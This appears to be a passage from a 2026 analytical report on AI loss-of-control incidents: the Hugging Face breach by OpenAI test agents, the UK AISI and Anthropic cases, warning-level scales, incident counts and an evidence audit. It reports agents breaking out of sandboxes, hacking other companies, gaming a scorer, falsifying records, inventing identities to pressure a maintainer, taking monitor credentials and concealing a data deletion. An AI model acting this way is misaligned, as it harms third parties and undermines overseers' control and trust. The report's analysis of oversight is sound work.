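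Better access also does not help with situations that the tests leave out. Anthropic learned of the most serious misbehaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview through internal use, because its automated tests struggled to reproduce long sessions on networked computers. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should centre on staged release and monitoring during use, with testing before release as only one part. By December 2026 OpenAI was combining fixed tests, observation of real use and AI agents that search for failures. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that the agents' findings depend on their access and resources, and do not show how often the same failures occur in real work.

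## The 2026 incidents compared with the definitions

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a detailed account. Another is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI. It reconstructs what the agents wrote to each other and in their own reasoning.

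### From a shared message board to another company's servers

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access, but they could all reach one shared service that supplied software packages.

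Agents had been misusing this service for weeks. In May, some agents in training began leaving notes for each other there, and by 26 May others had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

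The service broke down under the agents' traffic on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

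Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service and used it to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Impossible tasks seem to have prompted much of this activity. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

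On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that had leaked online, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 "workers", the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories.

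The attack then lost most of its participants at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's reconstruction and gets 17,613 actions since 9 July.

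Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged a different attack, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. On 20 July they linked the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, which disclosed its role the next day.

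### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as cheats looking for solutions online. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to fool this check.

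OpenAI had not included the check in its version of the test, so the agents could have received full marks for the flags they had already calculated.

The evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The investigators had AI agents read their reasoning and label every reason they gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
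| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When asked to pick one main reason, the labelling agents chose the scorer for about 60 of the 100 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and consider the two motives hard to separate, so it is safer to conclude that both were common than that one clearly outweighed the other.

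Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. The agents' reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues read a few weeks later, does not support the first claim. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Such doubts rarely changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. The second claim is better supported, since the agents showed little sign of wanting to damage Hugging Face for its own sake.

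Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that other agents could learn how the scorer behaved. OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to cooperate in this unplanned way because it had trained them to work together using an official tool. The threat of a failing score is less effective at deterring an agent that will sacrifice its own score for the group.

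The investigation covered little outside the week up to 13 July, so it left out the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they flagged every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them.

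### Incidents disclosed from July to November

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident later in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs (8%) agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

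Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates should not be read as fixed properties of the models, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The institute had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access without telling them what they must not do there. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. The faulty prompt doesn't explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in other runs where the task was workable.

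Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests where staff had connected models to the internet by mistake. Hindustan Times summarises them:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information, after its own attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
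- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to Gibson's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A warning does not necessarily mean that agents broke into an organisation's systems. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

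On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. Not all of these cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. The complaint also alleges that agents entered a foreign government's databases containing health information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

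The complaint also describes the September training run that OpenAI was slow to stop. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for about two more hours until people intervened.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, a few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote the scripts after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), but never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may come from safety training meant to help models resist planted instructions.

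### The verdicts

The table applies the four definitions to the main incidents. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on interpretation. California's SB 53 does not define loss of control, so for that law the table shows whether the event would be a reportable critical safety incident.

| Incident | Safety Report | European code | SB 53 | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Yes* | No* | Deviation* |
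| Takeover of part of OpenAI's systems | No* | Yes* | No* | Deviation* |
| AISI's test | No | Unclear* | No | Deviation |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No | Unclear* | No | Deviation |
| OpenAI's run of 20 September (alleged) | No | Unclear* | No | Deviation* |
| Email scripts that never ran | No | No | No | None |

The Hugging Face breach does not meet the *Safety Report*'s definition because there was a clear way to regain control. The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could stop them as soon as it knew what they were doing. The agents installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that accepted remote commands, but it was not a general-purpose AI and could do little without the agents.

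The takeover of OpenAI's own systems came closest to a loss of control. The agents had administrator rights and could issue themselves new credentials, so closing one account would not have kept them out. Responders had to rebuild a group of servers, a database and the storage behind them. Under the 2026 wording, the incident would count as a loss of control if the cost of this rebuild was "extremely" high. A rebuild that a company can begin within a day or two probably does not meet that threshold.

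Both conclusions would have been different if the agents had copied their weights to untraceable machines. OpenAI does not report that they did. It later moved the model family's weights into restricted storage.

The ExploitGym incident meets the European code's definition of loss of control if losing one of the code's three abilities is enough. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, but hundreds of them attacked another company instead, which is strong evidence that OpenAI could not reliably direct this model in this setting. The case is weaker if reliability should be judged with a product's usual safeguards in place, because OpenAI's later tests suggest that these can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer.

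The agents in AISI's test broke no explicit rule about using the internet, so the question is whether people have lost the ability to direct a model when it oversteps a limit they never stated. Most people would expect a ban on inventing identities to deceive a stranger to go without saying. Anthropic's cases vary more. Opus 4.7 may have been following its instructions against the wrong company, which would be more the fault of the people who set up the test than of the model. People could shut down the 20 September run, but two hours is slow, and the code doesn't specify how quickly a reliable shutdown must work.

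*SB 53.* None of the accounts describes a death or bodily injury, which rules out most of the law's categories. Reading a government's health records would not count either, even if they were private. The remaining category is deception of the developer. At least 96 of the transcripts from the Hugging Face breach, about 7%, contain records that agents had falsified in small tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt that it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The clause would apply only if fooling an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer and if doing so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It probably does not apply, because the agents reasoned about the scorer, not about people. Pho also reports that the law did not cover the hack.

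*Apollo Research.* On the dollar scale, every case that did harm is almost certainly a Deviation. According to the complaint, the Hugging Face breach occupied the company's security team for two weeks. If that meant 100 people working 80 hours each at $500 an hour, the cost would be $4 million, which scores about 45. The threshold for Bounded LoC is 350 times higher. But a Deviation is also supposed to be easy to contain, and this breach involved two companies, outside consultants and a rebuilt computing system. The email scripts did no harm, so they do not reach even the lowest degree. It's uncertain whether one conversation with an outside chatbot reaches it.

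### Speed, reach and the stop command

Earlier tests could only suggest how quickly people would notice and stop an agent that overstepped its limits. The 2026 incidents provide actual times, although companies do not report them in a standard way.

| Incident | Time until its operator noticed | Time from noticing to stopping | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | About 8 days | Already over when OpenAI noticed | 41 workers, several groups of servers, four private repositories |
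| Takeover of OpenAI's systems | Alert during the main takeover | 5 hours 34 minutes to begin; 10 days for the last model version | Administrator control of a group of servers; 956 stored secrets |
| AISI's test | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour | 19 actions against real people and organisations |
| OpenAI's run of 20 September (alleged) | Minutes | About 2 hours | One outside chatbot |

Time to detection depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI recognised on 19 July that something serious was happening. That was eight days after agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, 22 days after the first alert about the ExploitGym agents, and 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the package service. On the two earliest dates, people at OpenAI saw part of the activity and misjudged it. The longest delay in this case was between seeing a sign and understanding it, and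 a company that reports only how fast its sensors react would leave that delay out.

The delay in responding to the alert on 19 July gave agents time to extend their access. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents were reading stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They gained full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34 they captured a flag, which solved a challenge they had been set. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

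OpenAI has since set faster response targets. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Meeting these targets on 19 July would have stopped the agents well before they read the secrets. If the complaint is accurate, the September run lasted longer than the targets allow. In August, OpenAI had said it was still building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

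Nobody tested a stop command during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. Once OpenAI began stopping agents, it took days to find them all. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload of the model family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. Earlier runs had left secret keys behind, and on 19 July agents using a different model found these keys and used them to regain administrator access. Ending an agent's process therefore did not end everything it had made possible, which is the problem Lu's stricter check is meant to catch.

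AISI's one-hour response was much better, and it covered every run in the exercise. But GitHub still had to help remove what the agents had left on its site. In Anthropic's case, stopping Mythos 5 would not by itself have removed its package from the systems that had installed it.

These detection times are also biased because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered. The two critical cases that OpenAI took months to find or disclose would raise any average.

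### Losses of control, or failures inside tests

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," according to Hindustan Times. He cited the takeover of OpenAI's own computers and the Hugging Face breach, and warned that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

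OpenAI says the breach resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. AISI likewise reports only a small number of events in its own incident, under very specific conditions. It found no evidence that they caused real-world harm, and could not tell when the agent understood that its actions were real. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied to California's lawsuit by saying that every large AI developer faces such risks, which may be a fair objection to being singled out but gives little reassurance about control.

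According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face breach, since Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it. AISI also lacks this commercial motive because it has no model to sell.

Most of the disagreement is about which definition to use, and both sides can hold their positions without disputing the facts. Russell's description fits the looser wording of the European code and the UN panel. The calmer reading fits the Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI never lost the power to switch its models off.

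An unexplained event removed most of the agents attacking Hugging Face, and Hugging Face locked out the others, so OpenAI did not contain the attack. AISI has a better claim to have contained its incident, but it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

Because the events took place in tests, they are a poor guide to how often agents would do such things in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and tasks can be solved. The test setting is a weaker excuse for the failure of the sandbox, because OpenAI isolated these tests so that agents could misbehave without reaching anyone else. Developers also turn safeguards off on purpose to measure a model's maximum capabilities, so they will create similar conditions again with each more capable model.

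## Warning levels and counts of reported incidents

Continuous monitoring is needed to tell whether incidents like those of 2026 are becoming more common, and two organisations have tried it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a U.S. think tank, sorts the evidence into warning levels. The Loss of Control Observatory, in Britain, counts incidents that users report online.

### Seven indicators and six levels

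*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that U.S. intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War to anticipate events such as missile launches. Analysts list what an adversary would probably do before attacking, then watch for it. In the paper, an *indicator* is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred, in a laboratory or in ordinary use.

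| Indicator | What the AI system does | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight | Different treatment of susceptible users |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
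| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | A return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong objective | Good results in training, harmful ones in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned during use | Slow changes in truthfulness or compliance |

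The indicators overlap, so one act can count under several of them. In 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide this, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Some indicators are also very broad. They treat security flaws in about 12% of a large sample of AI-written files as goal misgeneralisation, although a lack of skill would explain the flaws equally well.

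The indicators feed into a scale of levels. "Production" means ordinary use outside tests.

| Level | What puts the reading there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Normal operation, with no indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that earlier anomalies are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
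| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective and harm at scale, or a system successfully pursuing misaligned objectives by itself, with cascading effects |

The reading therefore rises as indications spread from laboratories to ordinary use, become more frequent, occur together, and do harm.

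### Why the present is at Level 2

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no formal position on the current warning level in February 2026. But the Replit case they cited was at least an isolated production incident, which ruled out Levels 0 and 1.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, places that summer's incidents at Level 2. It covers the Hugging Face breach, the three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed by then, and the UK AI Security Institute's test. The report assigns this level because the agents had reached real systems and all the incidents involved the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. The incidents also shared three enabling conditions: developers or testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

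IST's Level 2 assessment is hard to derive from the scale, and another analyst could apply the same text and reach a different level. IST finds unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the most serious case from the UK test. Two indicators in the same system are a criterion for Level 3, and three in a single case are a criterion for Level 4. But every one of these incidents began in a controlled test, so a strict reader could argue for Level 1. Level 2 is reasonable if IST regards the incidents as sporadic and tied to unusual conditions, which the full description of that level allows.

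Level 4 lists four conditions, but it is unclear whether all of them must hold. If one is enough, the Replit case reached Level 4 in 2025. If all four are necessary, an agent that conceals serious harm could stay at a lower level because nobody has seen many other agents do the same.

The words "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread" also have no numerical definitions. IST could find out how much this matters by having several analysts independently assign levels to the same case files. It would also need to decide how long an incident counts. Level 1 requires that indications appear *exclusively* in research, so without a time limit, a single production incident would rule out Level 1 permanently.

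Later disclosures make Level 1 harder to defend. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, Anthropic reported on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions, several during regular use. These included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach protected data. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

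In December, IST author Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. If so, a warning level that stays at 2 would not show that the situation is stable.

### Reversible harm and the top level

The scale includes a line beyond which people cannot restore systems to a safe state without destructive measures. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma places this line between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 people can still intervene and correct course, while at Level 4 that ability "may start to break down".

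Most of the conditions for Level 4 do not measure how hard it would be to recover from an incident. The Replit agent concealed what it had done and caused measurable harm, but people could still restore the data. A model that secretly copied itself to an unknown machine might be much harder to recover, yet do no measurable harm for months. The levels combine the amount of evidence with the severity of the situation, which need not rise together. Apollo Research's three degrees avoid this particular problem because they classify events by the harm they do rather than by how often people observe them.

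Level 5 is easier to recognise, but mostly after the fact. Its first description requires that corrective measures be ineffective, and the surest way to establish this is to try them and see them fail. IST cites Britain's terrorism threat levels as a model, but the highest of those, "critical", means that an attack is highly likely in the near future, whereas Level 5 describes a failure that has already occurred.

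This flaw matters because people are supposed to act on warnings at the lower levels, and Levels 2 to 4 are the hardest to tell apart. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also concede that by Level 4 the systems concerned may already be in use at scale.

A drill could provide evidence that the scale leaves out. The Eurasia Review article proposes testing whether military operators can, under stress, revoke an AI system's authority in every process it has delegated, within the time the mission requires. Independent records must confirm the result. A failed drill would reveal a broken control mechanism even if no agent had ever tried to exploit it.

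### How the Observatory finds incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that monitoring began in November 2025 and relies on posts on X.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method, which has four stages:

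1. A program searches X for combinations of terms about AI and terms about scheming. It keeps only posts that contain an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation.
2. A first screening removes posts that do not appear to report a relevant incident.
3. The remaining posts receive a score out of nine for how clearly they show scheming or related behaviour.
4. The researchers merge reports of the same event. A case counts as an incident if it scores at least five.

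Requiring a transcript is better than collecting complaints because readers can see some of what the AI system wrote. Shared links are stronger evidence than screenshots because they show a longer conversation and users cannot doctor them. Agents that work through a command line can do more than the other systems, but they usually appear only in screenshots, which users can crop or edit.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues count "scheming-related" behaviour as well as scheming, so an incident can involve misaligned behaviour that isn't covert. Under their definitions, a single action against the user's intentions can qualify if the evidence is clear enough. For example, if an agent openly deletes a file after being told to keep it, the deletion could count as an incident.

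Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes some AI systems that imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act. It also describes a case in Australia where an agent called OpenClaw removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its user could have the place. The agent later apologised but could not put the stranger back.

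The gym case would count as a loss of control under the U.S. Senate bill, because the agent acted outside the scope its user intended. It falls far short of the Safety Report's definition, since the user could still switch the agent off. Many of the incidents the Observatory counts are better described as possible precursors to a loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues seem to use the term in the Safety Report's stricter sense. They cite the Observatory's hundreds of incidents, but wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their detection methods on real cases because nobody had confirmed any.

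### What the numbers show

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts, or about one for every 260. This ratio doesn't measure how often conversations go wrong, because the search selected posts that mention scheming, and people rarely post transcripts of agents following instructions.

The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. By late August the total for the year had passed 1,600.

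The doubling looks less dramatic over a longer period. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's figure of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. The newspaper was still quoting that figure in November. It is only about 8% higher than the previous peak of 10.5 a day, in March. The rise in July looked steep because June's count was roughly half the March peak. Because the count halved and doubled again within five months, it is a poor basis for projecting a trend.

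### How reports can double while agents improve

A *count* is the number of incidents somebody recorded. A *rate* is that number divided by the opportunities for an incident, such as the number of sessions in which people used an agent. The Observatory's count depends on three things:

counted incidents = sessions × incidents per session × share reported and found

Only the middle term describes how agents behave. The following numbers are invented.

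| | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 15 million | Up 50% |
| Incidents per 10,000 sessions | 1.0 | 0.8 | Down 20% |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,200 | Up 20% |
| Share reported and found | 15% | 25% | Up by two-thirds |
| Counted incidents | 150 | 300 | Doubled |

In this example, the incident rate per session fell, although the number of reported incidents doubled and more people experienced an incident. If use had grown by only 10% and the share of incidents reported had stayed the same, the same doubling would have meant that the rate rose by about 82%, so the count alone does not show whether the agents became safer.

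The share of incidents that users reported probably changed in July. An incident enters the count only if a user notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. News of the Hugging Face breach in the second half of the month could have made people more likely to do all three. Daily counts would help check this. If reports were already rising before Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, the news cannot explain the whole increase.

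Most of this year's cases also came from one group, software developers who use AI in their work, according to Eastern Eye. Developers are good at noticing when a coding agent misbehaves, but a patient whose hospital uses an AI system to schedule appointments may never learn that it broke a rule. If agents spread from programming into hospitals, the Observatory could miss a growing share of incidents.

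Shaffer Shane and colleagues try to account for public attention by comparing incidents with posts that discuss scheming. From the first month of their study to the last, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold while such posts rose 1.7-fold. Attention is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but growing use might explain the rest. If the number of incidents rises in proportion to both attention and use, agent use would have had to grow about 2.9-fold for the rate of incidents per use to stay constant. Such growth would be large but not implausible for a new kind of product.

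Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) provides better evidence of a change in behaviour. It reports that most cases did little harm but that the share in the more serious categories had risen. If people simply used agents twice as much, mild and serious incidents should both double, leaving the serious share unchanged. A rising share is therefore harder to explain by growth in use. It could still reflect a change in what people post, especially after a month of alarming news, or a shift towards riskier work.

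The Observatory's work is still useful, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several kinds of behaviour in ordinary use that researchers had previously reported only in experiments. The Observatory acknowledges that its total is probably too low.

### What a rate would require

The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about four in 100,000. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, 8% of runs included unsanctioned actions, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. Such rates are informative only if readers know what kind of sessions they cover. The UK institute had deliberately loosened its agents' restrictions, and the two organisations counted different things, so the gap does not show that those agents were 1,900 times worse.

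Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about what outsiders can learn by collecting and analysing public information, known as *open-source intelligence*. They recommend three kinds of monitoring. The first is collecting transcripts, as the Observatory does. The second is searching public records of internet addresses and security certificates for unexpected connections or copies of an AI system. The third is comparing a system's reports to its operators with its actions. Their support for the Observatory is not fully independent, because its lead researcher advised them on the paper.

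They regard public information as a complement to private records, which contain many of the most useful traces. A developer's logs can record how many sessions took place, what each agent did and whether anyone stopped it. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or replication as low from public sources but high if regulators can obtain private data. Cloud companies could also help, since the most capable models run on a few providers' machines and agents have to send their requests there.

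The private records evidently contain much more than the public count. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Episodes under examination are not confirmed incidents, so this number cannot replace the Observatory's count of 1,600.

For now, companies largely choose what to disclose. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI announced a new system for disclosing such incidents in September. The Observatory wants the British government to require companies to monitor and report serious incidents, according to Arab48. It also wants the authorities to have emergency powers, possibly including temporary limits on some AI services. The Observatory's operator has also asked companies to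 disclose minor incidents and near misses.

Mandatory reporting would reduce the bias from voluntary disclosure, but it could make a company that searches its logs thoroughly look more dangerous than a careless competitor, because the thorough company would report more incidents. Regulators would therefore need each company to report how many sessions it had, how many it checked and how it checked them. Someone outside the company would also have to verify a sample.

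The sample would have to be large. If one session in 10,000 goes wrong, a random sample of a million should contain about 100 incidents, and a doubling to 200 would be obvious. A fall to 80 could easily be chance. In a sample of 10,000 sessions, the same doubling would raise the expected number only from one to two, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Even complete company records would leave out agents that run on users' own computers, where no developer or cloud provider keeps a log. Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders can see less as agents move from cloud services to local machines. They want monitoring in place before that happens, with long-term funding from outside the AI industry so that the monitors do not depend on the companies whose systems they watch.

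## Whether the evidence can arrive in time

Evidence about loss of control works as a warning only if it is good enough to act on and arrives while people can still act. In an audit published in October 2026, Uuk and colleagues tried to judge how good the evidence is in 19 experimental studies. They had stopped looking for new studies 14 months earlier, which illustrates the problem of timing.

### How the audit grades evidence

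Uuk and colleagues used published accounts of how an AI system might escape control to list eight properties that would help it do so. Some studies test more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs to assess. Three of the researchers separately scored each pair on whether the test measures the property it names (*construct validity*), covers all of it (*content validity*) and gives a result that would hold elsewhere (*external validity*). For instance, a model that recognises a test question may only have seen it during training, which weakens construct validity.

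The possible scores were "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study *speculative* evidence on that property. Otherwise, a majority of "reasonable" scores (two or three) made it strong evidence, rated *highly plausible* if the study found the property and *highly implausible* if it did not. All other studies were rated *weakly plausible* or *weakly implausible*.

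The verdict on each property combines the studies. One strong study is enough for a "highly" verdict if no other study points the opposite way, even weakly. Weak studies that mostly agree produce a weak verdict. The verdict is speculative if the weak studies are about evenly split or if every study is speculative.

| Property | Studies that found it | Studies that did not | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
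| Agency: planning and acting by itself | 2 weak, 1 speculative | None | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 weak | 1 weak | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 weak | None | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how people score it | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible |
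| Situational awareness: using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 2 weak, 1 speculative | 1 strong, 2 weak | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 4 weak, 2 speculative | 1 weak | Weakly plausible |

These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely". A danger with a 1% chance of occurring and one with a 60% chance could both get that label if the experiments on them had similar flaws. Uuk and colleagues also call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", but only as a summary of the table. They do not combine the eight verdicts into one estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact.

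The label "speculative" also covers different weaknesses. The evidence on agency comes mostly from programming and other technical tasks, and no study tested whether the skill carries over to dangerous work. Most studies of deception prompted the model heavily. The only study of goal misgeneralisation may have measured inconsistent behaviour instead. The two studies of replication were of decent quality but reached opposite results, so the label there reflects conflicting evidence rather than a badly flawed experiment.

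### How much depends on the scoring rules

The rule about a single "insufficient" score made four of the 25 pairs speculative. Uuk and colleagues concede that the rule can hide useful information, since a positive result from an artificial setting gets the same label as a study that found nothing. The rule matters most for situational awareness. If the speculative study in that category had counted as weak evidence, the studies would have been split three to three, and the verdict might have been "speculative".

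That verdict is fragile in any case, because the weak studies are split two against two and one strong negative study decides it. When Uuk and colleagues considered how stricter and more lenient raters might score the studies, situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". No other property switched between implausible and plausible. With strict raters, six of the other seven would be speculative, and only strategic deception would stay weakly plausible.

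According to the audit, lenient raters could raise both agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". For deception, this is hard to reconcile with the rules, because one study provides weak evidence against it. That is enough to block a "highly" verdict, and more lenient scoring would not remove the study.

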